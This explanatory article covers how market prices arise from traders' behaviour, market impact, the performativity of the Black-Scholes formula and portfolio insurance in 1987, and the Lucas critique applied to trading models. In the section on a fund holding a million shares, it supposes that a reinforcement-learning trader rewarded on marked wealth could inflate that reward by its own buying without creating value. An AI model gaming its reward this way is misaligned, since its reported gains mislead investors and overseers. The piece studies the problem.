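# AI systems that optimize prices and returns made by other participants' behaviour

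## What does it mean for a price to consist of other people's behaviour?

A market price is a figure at which people have just traded or are offering to trade. Funds and banks treat it as a measurement and use it to value what they own. Researchers who build automated traders also treat it as a measurement. They usually train a program to maximize a return or the market value of a portfolio, both of which are calculated directly from prices.

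Unlike most measurements, a price is produced by the people who act on it, and many of them act on a guess about what the others will do. A program that maximizes a price can sometimes raise it just by trading, without making anything more valuable. Evidence on how often that happens is patchy. Most recorded market accidents involved programs that followed fixed rules, and most of what researchers know about programs that learn comes from simulation.

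### How a price forms

Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of every outstanding offer to buy (a bid) or sell (an ask), with its price and size. *More statistical properties of order books and price impact* (2008), an analysis of Nasdaq data, describes how a new buy order trades at once if its price is at or above the lowest ask, and otherwise joins the list and waits.

Suppose the last trade in some company's shares was at $10.00, and the book holds these offers to sell:

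| Asking price | Shares on offer | Cost of taking them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10.00 | 4,000 | $40,000 |
| $10.05 | 4,000 | $40,200 |
| $10.10 | 4,000 | $40,400 |
| $10.15 | 4,000 | $40,600 |
| $10.20 | 4,000 | $40,800 |

If a buyer wants 20,000 shares immediately, they take all five lines, pay $202,000 (an average of $10.10 a share) and leave the last price at $10.20. The price can reach $10.20 without anyone having learned anything about the company, because one seller was willing to sell 4,000 shares at that price and the buyer was in a hurry.

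Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, traders who quote both a bid and an ask and earn the gap between them, called the spread. They try to hold almost no stock. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, a study of Tokyo Stock Exchange records, note that market makers typically switch between buying and selling in under a minute. They risk trading with a customer who knows something they don't, or who has just begun a long series of purchases.

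The rule in *Price Impact* (Bouchaud, 2009) for quoting under that danger is to pick prices you won't regret, whichever way the next order goes. Suppose a typical purchase raises the price by one cent and a typical sale lowers it by one cent. If the next order is equally likely to be either, the market maker asks one cent above the last price and bids one cent below it. If recent buying makes another purchase three times as likely as a sale, the ask drops to half a cent above the last price and the bid to one and a half cents below, because only the surprising part of an order should move the price. The spread is two cents in both cases. The market maker's quotes therefore depend on a forecast of other people's orders.

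### Why buying moves the price

Market impact is the change in price that a trade causes, part of it temporary and part lasting. Lillo (2021) points out in *Order flow and price formation* that because every trade has a buyer and a seller, it isn't obvious in advance which way a trade should push the price.

Bouchaud lists three explanations. Traders may be good at forecasting, in which case they buy before rises that would have happened anyway and their orders don't affect the price. Or orders may reveal private information, which leads other people to revise their valuations. Or the effect may be mechanical, because an extra buy order uses up offers to sell and so raises the price whether or not the buyer knew anything. Economists who favour the second explanation speak of price discovery, because they think a true price exists and trading uncovers it. *Price formation in financial markets*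 (2022) contrasts this with price formation, in which the traders' interaction through the order book produces the price.

The size of the effect is better established than its cause. On average an order of size Q moves the price by

I(Q) = Y σ √(Q / V),

where V is the volume traded in a day, σ is the share's daily volatility (roughly, the size of its usual daily move) and Y is a constant that Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, put at between 0.5 and 1. Quadrupling an order only doubles its impact. An order for 1 percent of the day's volume, in a share that moves 2 percent a day, shifts the price by 0.1 to 0.2 percent. There are many theories of why the relation is a square root and, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025), no consensus.

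Maitrier and colleagues used Tokyo records that, unlike public data, identify traders. Large investors split a big order into many small ones. The researchers shuffled the identities on the small orders, so that each "big order" became a random collection of unrelated traders' orders, and found the same square-root impact as for the real ones. They conclude that impact is essentially mechanical, which may be a little too strong. Orders on the exchange are anonymous, and if market makers treat every order as possibly informed, a shuffled set should have the same impact as a real one. The test does support the weaker claim that an uninformed trader's order moves the price about as much as a well-informed trader's.

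A trade's impact on the price also fades, and Bouchaud explains why it has to. Investors split large orders into smaller ones, so purchases tend to follow purchases for days. If each purchase raised the price permanently, prices would drift predictably, and for the most part they don't.

### Making a price and influencing one

"Other people's behaviour determines the price" can mean that their behaviour causes the price or that it constitutes the price. Mäki (2013) explains the difference in *Performativity*, starting from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that saying some sentences performs the act they mention. Saying "I apologize" is itself the apology, not a cause of it. Likewise, when a trader answers an offer with "done", the word is the agreement, provided the circumstances are right. Mäki calls this relation constitution. An economic theory, by contrast, affects a market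 through ordinary causation. People read the theory, believe it and place orders because of it, and then others react to those orders, though any of them could have decided otherwise. Sociologists such as Donald MacKenzie and Michel Callon use the word "performativity" for cases where using a model or theory changes the thing it describes. Mäki thinks the word blurs the difference between constitution and causation.

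His examples are deals, but the point extends easily to prices. The last price is the number in the latest deal, and the best bid is the highest price anyone in the order book is offering to pay. Without the deals and offers, there would be no price. The sociologist Kieran Healy makes the same point about whole exchanges, which, unlike Halley's Comet, can't carry on without the people whose actions make them up.

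A price that consists of people's behaviour can still be accurate or inaccurate, just as a jury's verdict consists of what the jurors declare but can be right or wrong about the defendant. Bidders may know a good deal about a share's fundamental value, which is what it is worth for the income it will pay, apart from what others will bid for it. When they do, the price will reflect what they know.

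The distinction between constituting a price and causing one matters most for a trader big enough to move the market. When the buyer cleared five lines of the book, the purchase itself made the last price $10.20. Nobody had to respond, and the buyer didn't need to predict what anyone would do. Whether the price is still $10.20 tomorrow depends on how the purchase affects sellers, who may take it as news and raise their offers, or may refill the book at $10.00. *Limit Order Books* (2010) gives an example with the same two steps. A purchase immediately raises the lowest ask from $1.5438 to $1.5439, and it might have a lasting effect if another trader then decides to post an offer at $1.5442.

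Several philosophers have defended the wider use of "performativity". Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, grants that causing and constituting are different but argues that Austin's scheme also covers the effects an utterance has on its hearers, so Mäki uses the word more narrowly than Austin did. That dispute is mostly about a word, and Guala (2016) raises a more difficult objection. On his account, a speech act works chiefly by coordinating people's beliefs, and a pricing formula that all the traders use does that too. The formula does coordinate beliefs, but somebody still has to post the quotes, and it would set no prices if every trader stopped using it.

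### Guesses about guesses

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects the others to pick. The others are doing the same, so she ends up guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

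In Keynes's financial version, you believe that an investment's future income justifies a price of 30, and it costs 25 today. If you also believe that the market will value it at 20 in three months, it isn't sensible to buy now. This is rational because you can sell at any time. Someone who had to hold the investment permanently would pay the 25.

Keynes bases this on argument and observation, without data, and he allows for exceptions. Some people do buy on long-term prospects, and he says it makes a vast difference whether they predominate. But he expects them to run greater risks and be less able to borrow than those who try to guess what the crowd will do.

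Many of the orders that make up a price rest on beliefs about other people's orders, and the order book alone doesn't show those beliefs. A program that analyzes past prices is therefore largely analyzing the habits of other participants, who can change them.

### The fund with a million shares

Go back to the buyer of the 20,000 shares, and suppose it is a fund that already owned 1,000,000 of them.

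Funds mark their holdings to market, which means valuing them at the latest market price, whether or not they could all be sold at that price. IFRS 13, the IFRS Foundation's fair-value standard, requires something very close to this. A holding that trades in an active market must be valued at the quoted price times the quantity held, with no discount for its size, even if normal daily trading could not absorb the whole holding.

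Before the purchase, the fund's million shares stood at $10,000,000. Afterwards it has 1,020,000 shares marked at $10.20, or $10,404,000, and it has spent $202,000 in cash. Its marked wealth has risen by $202,000. (That this equals the cost of the purchase is a coincidence of the numbers.) In general, a fund that holds H shares and buys q more at an average price p̄, while the price goes from p₀ to p₁, records a gain of

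H(p₁ − p₀) + q(p₁ − p̄).

Here the first term is $200,000 and the second is $2,000, so nearly all of the gain comes from shares that the fund didn't trade. Nothing about the company has changed. The fund could not sell a million shares at $10.20, so their liquidation value, the amount they would fetch in an actual sale, is lower than their value on paper. If half the rise fades, the fund is still up $100,000 on paper. If all of it fades, the fund has lost $2,000, because it paid ten cents too much for each of 20,000 shares.

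Something like this happens in real markets. *Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024) studies the daily holdings of 1,868 US exchange-traded funds from 2019 to 2024. When money flows into such a fund, the fund buys more of what it already owns, which raises the value of those holdings. One fund in the data held positions worth twenty times the daily trading in its shares. The paper estimates that about half of the initial impact reverses within five to ten days. Yet investors responded to returns that came from the fund's own buying almost exactly as strongly as they did to other returns. The paper gain can therefore bring in real money, at the expense of investors who arrive late. These funds were mostly reinvesting inflows mechanically, so the study is evidence about the feedback but not about how a learning program would use it.

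Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives information, such as recent prices and its own holdings, and takes an action, such as buying or selling. It then gets a reward, a number calculated by a formula the designer chose, and training makes it favour the actions that earn the most reward over time. For a trading program, the reward is often the change in marked wealth. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) includes a toy trading environment in which wealth is cash plus position times the next closing price, and the reward is the logarithm of new wealth divided by old wealth. By that formula, the fund's purchase earns a reward of about 0.02 (assuming it had just enough cash to pay for the shares), about the same as if it had simply held the shares while good news raised their price by 2 percent.

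In training, the purchase would not have earned this gain, because the toy environment reads its prices from a fixed table. *Plan Before You Trade* (2026) describes this as the standard price-taker assumption, that the next state of the market doesn't depend on what the program does, and warns that it may fail for large or aggressive trades. Assumptions about trading costs can also have a large effect. Abbade and Costa simulated trading in Nasdaq 100 shares and replaced a flat fee with a cost that grows with the size of the trade. One untuned algorithm's trading costs fell from $200,000 a day to $8,000. That comparison is about overtrading, though, and doesn't show whether a learner would discover the fund's gain for itself.

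This problem is known generally as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* attributes the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds. The fund's purchase fits a subtype of the causal kind, metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly without bringing the goal any closer. If the goal is wealth after the impact has worn off completely, the measure shows a gain of $202,000 and the goal shows a loss of $2,000.

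A human manager might notice that the gain was hollow, or might not care. If a program is rewarded for marked wealth, nothing in its reward distinguishes the $202,000 from any other profit. So how do learning systems behave when their reward depends on both other people's trades and their own, and changes again as the others respond?

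## Can a financial model make itself true or false?

Traders used pricing formulas long before they used programs that learn, and sociologists have closely studied how one of them, a formula for pricing stock options, affected the market it described. Traders in Chicago adopted it in the 1970s, and option prices moved towards the prices it produced. A selling method derived from it may have deepened the crash of October 1987. This history shows how a calculation can affect the prices that go into it, but it concerns people and fixed rules, so it can't show what a learning program would do.

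### What counts as performativity

In 1998 Callon wrote that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". His claim is hard to disagree with because he counted any activity aimed at understanding or equipping markets as economics, whether or not it took place in a university. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, distinguished weaker and stronger versions of the claim.

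The weakest form of performativity, generic performativity, requires only that traders, regulators or other practitioners use a theory. If using the theory also affects what happens, MacKenzie calls it effective performativity. This is harder to establish, because people sometimes cite a theory while doing what they would have done anyway. Using a theory can also make the market more like the theory's description of it, which is called Barnesian performativity (after the sociologist Barry Barnes), or less like it, which is called counterperformativity.

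"Self-fulfilling prophecy" is a more familiar phrase for Barnesian performativity. MacKenzie avoids it partly because prophecies work through belief, and a formula can also work through software and office procedures. The formula can then move prices even if the people using them doubt it or have never heard of it.

### The option formula

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, called the strike, on or before a set date. A put option gives the right to sell. At the end of the 1960s the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes worked out what an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton refined their argument, which rests on copying the option with ordinary trades.

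Suppose a share costs $100 today and will cost either $110 or $90 tomorrow, and that interest is zero. A call option with a strike price of $100 will pay either $10 or nothing. An investor can copy this option by buying half a share for $50, using $5 of their own money and borrowing $45. If the share rises, the half share is worth $55, which leaves $10 after repaying the loan. If the share falls, the half share is worth $45, which leaves nothing. Since the copy costs $5, the option should cost $5 too, whatever the odds of a rise. If the option cost $6, the investor could sell it, buy the copy and keep $1 at no risk.

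Black, Scholes and Merton repeated this step continuously, adjusting the copy at every moment. To do so they assumed that trading is free and that everyone can borrow and lend at the same riskless rate. They also assumed that share prices follow a lognormal random walk, in which each move is independent of the last and very large moves almost never happen. And they assumed, as MacKenzie says finance theorists typically did, that you can buy and sell at the market price without changing it. The price of a call is then

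C = S N(d₁) − K e^(−rT) N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the share price, K the strike, T the time left in years, r the riskless rate and σ the share's volatility. N(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. N(d₁) is the number of shares in the copy (half a share in the example), and the last term is the loan.

Traders can look up every input to the formula except σ, the share's volatility. They can also take an option's market price and solve for the volatility that would produce it, which they call the implied volatility. With interest at zero and volatility at 20 percent, a three-month call on a $100 share with a $100 strike is worth $3.99. If it trades at $5.98, its implied volatility is 30 percent.

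Volatility is supposed to be a property of the share, so if the model is right, a graph of implied volatility against strike should be flat.

### Chicago from 1973 to 1987

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the first day. MacKenzie and Bamford report in *Counterperformativity* that the exchange's calls traded 30 to 40 percent above those prices. At that premium, the three-month call above would have traded at about $5.20 to $5.60 instead of $3.99. Gladstein phoned Scholes and told him, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it, and Gladstein went down the hall to ask for more money so that he could sell overpriced options.

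Prices soon fell towards the model's level. Black sold traders printed sheets of theoretical prices, and some traders quoted prices straight from them. Traders also began to talk in the formula's terms. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago options firm, the morning meeting was about whether to buy or sell volatility. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, credited the formula with ending the suspicion that options were a form of gambling.

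MacKenzie's best evidence for Barnesian performativity is a practice called spreading. Black's instructions to subscribers explained how to find two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, then buy the one with the lower implied volatility and sell the other. Trades like this pull implied volatilities together. The economist Mark Rubinstein later tested the model on the exchange's records from August 1976 to August 1978, mainly by checking whether implied volatility was flat across strikes, and found that it broadly was. But traders had been looking for exactly the deviations that would have made the model fail this test.

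The data don't allow much more precision than "broadly." In one case, Rubinstein found the same option on Polaroid shares trading at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50, a range of nearly 8 percent, while the share price, the main input, stayed at $37.50. He sensibly used weighted averages and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, but excluding those periods also removed some of the most frantic trading.

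The model stopped fitting well in October 1987. On the 19th, the Dow Jones fell 22.6 percent, its worst day ever, and futures on the S&P 500, which are contracts that track the value of a large basket of shares, fell 29 percent. The economists Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that, if prices followed the model's random walk, a fall like the one in the futures had a probability of 10 to the power of −160.

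Implied volatilities have differed across strikes ever since. Index options with low strikes, which protect against a crash, now usually have higher implied volatilities than those with higher strikes, a pattern called the volatility skew. The skew can more than double an option's price. At 20 percent volatility, a three-month put with a strike of $90 on a $100 share is worth 71 cents. If traders price that put at 28 percent while still using 20 percent for the $100 strike, it costs $1.73.

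### Selling as prices fall

A pension fund worried about a crash can buy puts, but they are expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realized that a fund could use the Black-Scholes argument to make its own puts. To copy a put, the fund holds cash and sells shares, and it has to sell more shares as the price falls. Leland and others sold this service to institutions as portfolio insurance.

Take a fund with 1,000,000 shares at $100 that wants protection below $90 for the next three months. With volatility at 20 percent and interest at zero, the formula gives roughly this schedule for a sudden fall:

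| Share price | Total shares the fund should have sold |
| --- | --- |
| $100 | 135,000 |
| $95 | 277,000 |
| $90 | 480,000 |
| $85 | 699,000 |
| $80 | 870,000 |

The share price is an input to this table. When the price reaches $95, the fund sells another 142,000 shares, but the formula doesn't account for the possibility that this sale could push the price to $94. That may be accurate enough for one fund in a very large market, but not when many funds follow the same table.

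Suppose that insurers together sell g shares for every dollar the price falls, and that each share they sell lowers the price by k dollars. Bad news that takes x dollars off the price leads them to sell gx shares. Those sales take off another kgx dollars, which leads to more sales. The total fall is

x + kgx + (kg)²x + … = x / (1 − kg),

provided kg is less than 1. If kg is one half, a $5 shock becomes a $10 fall. If kg is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the fall continues until somebody else decides to buy or the insurers give up. (Real market impact isn't proportional to the size of the order, so this is only a sketch.) Options traders call the situation a gamma trap, gamma being the rate at which the required hedge changes as the price moves.

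A former staff member of the presidential task force recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that institutions were hedging $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in this way when the crash came. Leland says that on the day of the crash, his firm's futures trader told his bosses that making all the required sales would drive prices to zero.

### What the inquiries found

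The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on 19 October, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. One insurer, Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, was acting for General Motors' fund. Financial History (2018) reports that the firm's orders that day were for thirteen blocks of two million shares, worth almost $1.1 billion. Those 26 million shares were about 4 percent of the roughly 600 million traded on the New York Stock Exchange that day.

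According to the task force, a bad trade deficit and a proposed tax law started the decline, and insurers then began selling mechanically, whatever the price. Other institutions saw this, expected more selling and sold first. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity", meaning that the insurers had adopted strategies that needed far more buyers than the market could supply.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, agreed that portfolio insurers sold a great deal but came to a different conclusion about whether their selling drove the fall. Its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) put sales by hedging institutions at 10 to 30 percent of daily trading in S&P 500 futures on 16, 19 and 20 October. An interim study, covered in the Los Angeles Times article *CFTC Study Fails to Link Index Arbitrage to Crash*, had put portfolio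 insurers' share at 12 to 24 percent on the 19th.

CFTC staff tested the "cascade theory", in which insurers sell futures, making them cheap compared with shares. Arbitrageurs then buy the futures and sell the shares, and the fall in shares makes the insurers sell again. But the insurers didn't sell most heavily when futures prices were weakest. Arbitrage dropped off after 2 p.m., and many insurers sold less than their plans called for. A week later prices still hadn't recovered. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

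The timing evidence is weaker than it looks, because if other traders sold in expectation of the insurers' sales, the price would have moved before the insurers' orders arrived. The price's failure to recover is stronger evidence, since the effect of uninformed selling usually fades. The record falls on foreign exchanges are also some evidence. Portfolio insurance most likely made a serious fall worse, but neither inquiry measured by how much. MacKenzie and Alice Bamford, a literary theorist, call the crash counterperformative only to the extent that the insurers' sales worsened it.

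### Gaming a model, and choosing one to be wrong

MacKenzie and Bamford describe two other routes to counterperformativity. One led to the banking crisis of 2007–08. Credit-rating agencies published their models for rating bundles of mortgages and other debts, and let banks download them as software. A bank could then search for the highest-yielding bundle that would still get a high rating. Because higher yield usually comes with higher risk, this was close to searching for the riskiest bundle that could get that rating. Bankers often searched by trial and error, but MacKenzie and Bamford interviewed two people who had helped build systems to automate the search.

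In 2006, the agency Standard & Poor's made assumptions about how often securities backed by subprime mortgages would default, and the actual rates were around a hundred times higher. MacKenzie and Bamford think the assumptions were defensible given past experience, and that bankers made them false by building securities to exploit them. That is plausible, but the hundredfold error also includes the many defaults that the collapse in house prices would have caused anyway. The search programs used to build the securities had fixed goals, and nobody has suggested that they learned, but this is the closest historical case to a machine maximizing a flawed measure.

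In the other case, people wanted the model to be wrong. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and the seller of every exchange-traded option in the United States. It protects itself by demanding deposits, called margin, and sets their size using a model of possible price moves.

When a bell-curve model sets margin deposits, one terrible day can raise them sharply. If a share has moved by 1 percent on each of the last 100 days, its estimated volatility is 1 percent a day. If one of those moves is replaced with a 20 percent fall, the estimate rises to 2.2 percent. Deposits set in proportion to that estimate more than double overnight, when firms are already short of cash, and the demand for money can add to the turmoil.

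The corporation therefore switched to a Lévy distribution, a family of curves in which extreme moves are much more common. A parameter called alpha sets how common they are. The corporation's statisticians settled on about 1.65, whereas a value of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve. One extreme move barely changes the estimates in such a model, so margin doesn't suddenly rise. The corporation assumed that extreme moves were common in order to make them less likely. An interviewee explained this reasoning to MacKenzie during his fieldwork in Chicago in 1999 and 2000. The interview is good evidence of what the corporation intended, but not of whether markets became any calmer.

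### Did the formula ever fit?

MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that option theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it in arbitrage, not because it had discovered an existing pattern in prices. In *On Performativity* (2017), Brisset replies that the option-pricing formula never made itself true. He takes the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the formula.

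Both sides may be right, because the theory describes share prices as well as option prices. If all traders price options from the same formula with the same volatility, the line of implied volatility against strike price will be flat even when shares behave in ways the formula practically rules out. Brisset's objection is convincing about shares, which once fell in a single day by an amount that had a probability of 10 to the power of −160 under the model. MacKenzie and Bamford concede that nobody could create a literal Black-Scholes world, since trading has always had costs. They also accept Mäki's point that the formula affects prices through ordinary causes, and not just by being stated. This leaves the narrower claim that for some years the use of the formula helped to bring the prices of options on the same share into line with each other.

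Healy objects that people "perform" any theory they use in a market, in a weak sense, and he finds this too easily true to be interesting. MacKenzie seems to see some merit in this objection. *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026), which describes a review he co-wrote of 3,532 works, includes the admission that the word risked becoming "a vague slogan".

MacKenzie rejects the other extreme, the idea that any formula would have come true if important enough people had endorsed it. He points out that if Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and doubled the price of every call, people using the formula would have lost money to those who traded against them. Healy accepts the example and asks why MacKenzie then makes so little of it. A bad formula would have gone through the same loop between trading and testing and still failed, so the Black-Scholes formula succeeded partly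 because it worked. Healy compares it to a winning trick that someone discovers in a game, which really works but changes the game once everyone knows it.

This seems right, and the option market lets us state it more exactly. Traders who spread compare options on the same share with each other, so they would flatten the line whether the average implied volatility was 15 percent or 40, and something else has to set the level. A trader who sells an option at an implied volatility of 28 percent, and hedges it, makes money if the share's actual volatility turns out to be 20 percent, even if nobody else has heard of the formula. The fall from Gladstein's 30 to 40 percent overpricing is therefore decent evidence that the formula was roughly right, while the flat line is more likely to be something its users produced. But both changes could also have come from the exchange, which opened in the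 same year that the formula was published and replaced private deals through brokers with standard contracts that professionals competed to trade.

*Performative Power in Science* answers the charge of triviality by treating performativity as a matter of degree. How much a model changes its subject depends on how far it reaches, how widely people accept it and how relevant it is to them. One fund following Leland's schedule would hardly have mattered, so the question about 1987 is what happened when funds with tens of billions of dollars followed it together.

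### Telling the two accounts apart

The most useful test of whether the model shaped prices or was already roughly right would compare similar options, on the same exchange and the same days, whose traders did and didn't have Black's sheets. If the model was simply right, competition should have brought prices in both groups close to the model's. If traders' use of the model moved prices, the options without sheets should have lagged behind. Exchanges in Philadelphia, New York, San Francisco, London and Amsterdam opened later, and if traders there adopted the formula at different times, comparing them would help separate the formula's effect from the effect of having an exchange at all.

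Hedging profits also help test the model. If it is right, a trader who sold options at the formula's price and followed its hedge should roughly break even over many years. If low-strike puts matched the formula only because everyone used it, selling them should lose money once the sample includes a crash. October 1987 is some evidence for the second case, but it is only one month of data.

The skew is some evidence against the strongest Barnesian reading. Traders kept using the formula after the crash, but implied volatility never became flat across strike prices again, so use alone was not enough to keep prices in line with the formula. A defender of that reading could answer that traders were by then using the formula differently, to convert prices into implied volatilities rather than to decide what an option was worth.

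To test whether the insurers' selling caused much of the crash, we should compare the shares they sold most heavily with similar shares. If it did, the heavily sold shares should have fallen further on 19 October and then recovered more. But more than half of the selling that the task force counted was in index futures, and selling these pushes down all five hundred shares in the index at once. To test the effect of that selling, we would have to compare shares in the index with similar shares outside it.

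## Why can a model that forecasts well fail once it trades?

The portfolio insurers of 1987 followed a formula that assumes a sale doesn't move the price. People who build forecasting models for trading have a similar problem. They test a model on past prices, which other people's trades produced, but once the model trades, it can move prices too. Its forecasts can therefore be accurate in a properly run test and wrong in the market.

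### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when they advised governments. By the early 1970s they had large statistical models that forecast the next few quarters well, and they used the same models to predict the effects of policy changes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict what a new policy will do. The model's equations summarize how people behave, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the equations.

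One of Robert Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Suppose sellers see the price of their own goods immediately but learn about other prices late. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices are going up, so they produce a little more. If inflation averages 2 percent, output will be high in a year of 4 percent inflation, and an economist with enough data will find a stable relation between the two. But if the government then holds inflation at 4 percent permanently, sellers come to expect it and output returns to normal, because only unexpected inflation raised it. More data from the 2 percent years would have made the economist's estimate more precise, but wouldn't have helped the government make this decision.

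The resulting errors can be large. Lucas calculated, on rough assumptions, that an investment tax credit could have about seven times more effect if companies expected it to disappear soon than if they expected it to last. He also noticed that forecasters kept their models accurate by adjusting them after each run of errors. These adjustments help with next quarter's forecast but not with predicting the effect of an untried policy.

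A fund that finds a pattern in past prices and puts a lot of money behind it is doing much the same thing as the government in Lucas's argument. Unlike a government, a small trader can change strategy without anyone noticing.

### What past prices can't reveal

*Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026), a theoretical paper, separates a model's historical risk from its deployment risk. Historical risk is the model's expected error when no one trades on its forecasts, and deployment risk is its expected error when those forecasts drive trades. Schmitt calls the difference the feedback gap. The gap depends on how much money is traded on the model's forecasts, so the same model has a different deployment risk at each level of adoption.

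In his simplest case, the next return is

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε.

Here H is the history available to the model, μ(H) is the expected return if the model doesn't trade, A is the size of its trade, and ε is noise. The feedback coefficient β is how much each unit of trading changes the return.

While the model only watches, A is zero and β has no effect. Suppose a signal has usually come before a 1 percent rise, and a program starts buying one unit whenever it sees the signal. If β is zero, the program earns 1 percent. If β is −0.5, it earns 0.5 percent, and if β is −1.5, it loses 0.5 percent, because its own buying lowers the return by more than 1 percentage point. Price records from before the program started are the same in all three cases, so more of them wouldn't help to tell the cases apart, which is Schmitt's first theorem.

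The coefficient can also be positive, for example if the analyst measures the return from just before the purchase. The program's buying can then make a bad forecast come true. If the program forecasts a return of 1.5 percent when the return would have been 1 percent without its trading, and its buying adds the other 0.5 percentage points, the forecast is correct on average. A low deployment risk therefore doesn't show that a model is right about what an asset is worth.

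The theorem is less restrictive in practice because past data include other people's orders, which researchers have used to estimate market impact, including the square-root formula. A fund can use those estimates, and Schmitt accepts simulators calibrated in this way as a source of evidence. But the estimates are averages over many traders, so a fund's β may be quite different if it trades on an unusual signal or on the same signal as fifty other funds.

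### When the better forecaster becomes the worse one

Schmitt's second theorem is that feedback can reverse the ranking of two models. In his example, a signal H has mean zero and variance 1. If nobody trades on H, the next return is H plus noise with variance 0.25. A full-strength forecaster predicts H, which is the correct expected return, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of H.

Traders then buy in proportion to the forecast, and their buying reduces the return that is left. If the forecast is cH and adoption is α, the return becomes H − 1.35αcH plus noise, where 1.35 is the strength of the feedback. The expected squared error is

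(c(1 + 1.35α) − 1)² + 0.25.

The table gives the average return that follows a signal of 1, and each forecaster's error, when traders adopt that forecaster.

| Adoption | Return, full-strength (forecast 1) | Error | Return, cautious (forecast 0.25) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 2.07 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

With no adoption, the full-strength forecaster is much more accurate than the cautious one. Their errors are equal at an adoption of about 0.44. At full adoption, the full-strength forecaster has nearly five times the error of the cautious one and gets the direction wrong, so its signal to buy comes before a fall.

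The cautious forecaster improves with adoption, but only because its forecasts were too low to begin with and its followers' trades bring returns down towards them. Someone who knew the strength of the feedback could do better than either by forecasting 1/(1 + 1.35α) of the signal. At full adoption this is about 0.43, which brings the error back down to 0.25. (Whether a program could find that number by retraining on the results of its own trades is a separate problem.)

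A model with lower forecasting error can also earn less profit. Suppose each position is proportional to the forecast and earns the return in the table. The full-strength forecaster then makes more money than the cautious one until adoption reaches about 0.59, and it only starts to lose money at about 0.74. A fund that switched to the cautious model at 0.44, where that model's error becomes the lower of the two, would give up profit. So the theorem is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on historical error, but a ranking based on deployment error could mislead a fund too.

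### Learning about feedback by trading at random

To estimate β, a fund needs its trades to vary independently of its signal to some degree. If it always buys when the signal appears, it can't separate the return the signal predicted from the effect of its own buying. If it instead flips a coin each time the signal appears and buys only on heads, the average difference in returns between heads and tails is the effect of buying. Schmitt's third theorem covers the general case, in which a fund randomizes its trades and fits a linear relation between returns, signals and trades. The estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations and is larger when the trades vary little independently of the signal.

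A fund can measure how much its orders move prices by flipping a coin to decide whether to place each one, but this can take many flips. Suppose each order shifts the price by 0.1 percent, in a stock that moves 2 percent a day. To distinguish that shift from zero at two standard errors, the fund needs about 6,400 flips, if the daily returns are independent. A large fund that trades hundreds of stocks could manage that in weeks, and measuring returns over minutes instead of days would reduce the noise. But during the test, the fund has to skip about half the trades it thinks are profitable.

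The theorem covers only short-run, linear feedback. Actual price impact grows roughly with the square root of order size, so an estimate from small orders would overstate the effect of large ones. More seriously, β is estimated under one pattern of behaviour, which is the problem Lucas warned about. If other traders notice the fund's orders and start buying ahead of them, or if ten competitors adopt the same signal, last month's experiment no longer applies. Lucas thought that responses to a policy become predictable when people understand the rule behind it. Governments can announce their rules, but a fund that published its trading rule would invite others to trade against it.

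### When a historical test is enough

Most traders are small, and Schmitt also proves a bound that shows when they can ignore all this. The feedback gap is at most

L × the average of κ|A|,

where |A| is the size of the trade, κ is the most that one unit of trading can shift the distribution of returns, and L is how fast the penalty for an error grows. (L is 1 if the penalty is the absolute error. The bound doesn't cover squared error unless returns have a limit.) A very complicated model that trades tiny amounts can have a negligible gap, and a simple rule with billions of dollars behind it can have a huge one.

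By the square-root formula, an order for 0.01 percent of the day's volume in the same share shifts the price by 0.01 to 0.02 percent. That shift is small next to a daily move of 2 percent, but it should be compared with the profit the fund expects. If the signal is worth 0.1 percent a day, the shift takes 10 to 20 percent of that profit, and an order a hundred times larger would take all of it. A historical test can therefore be good enough for judging a model's forecasting error and still be misleading about whether the model will make money.

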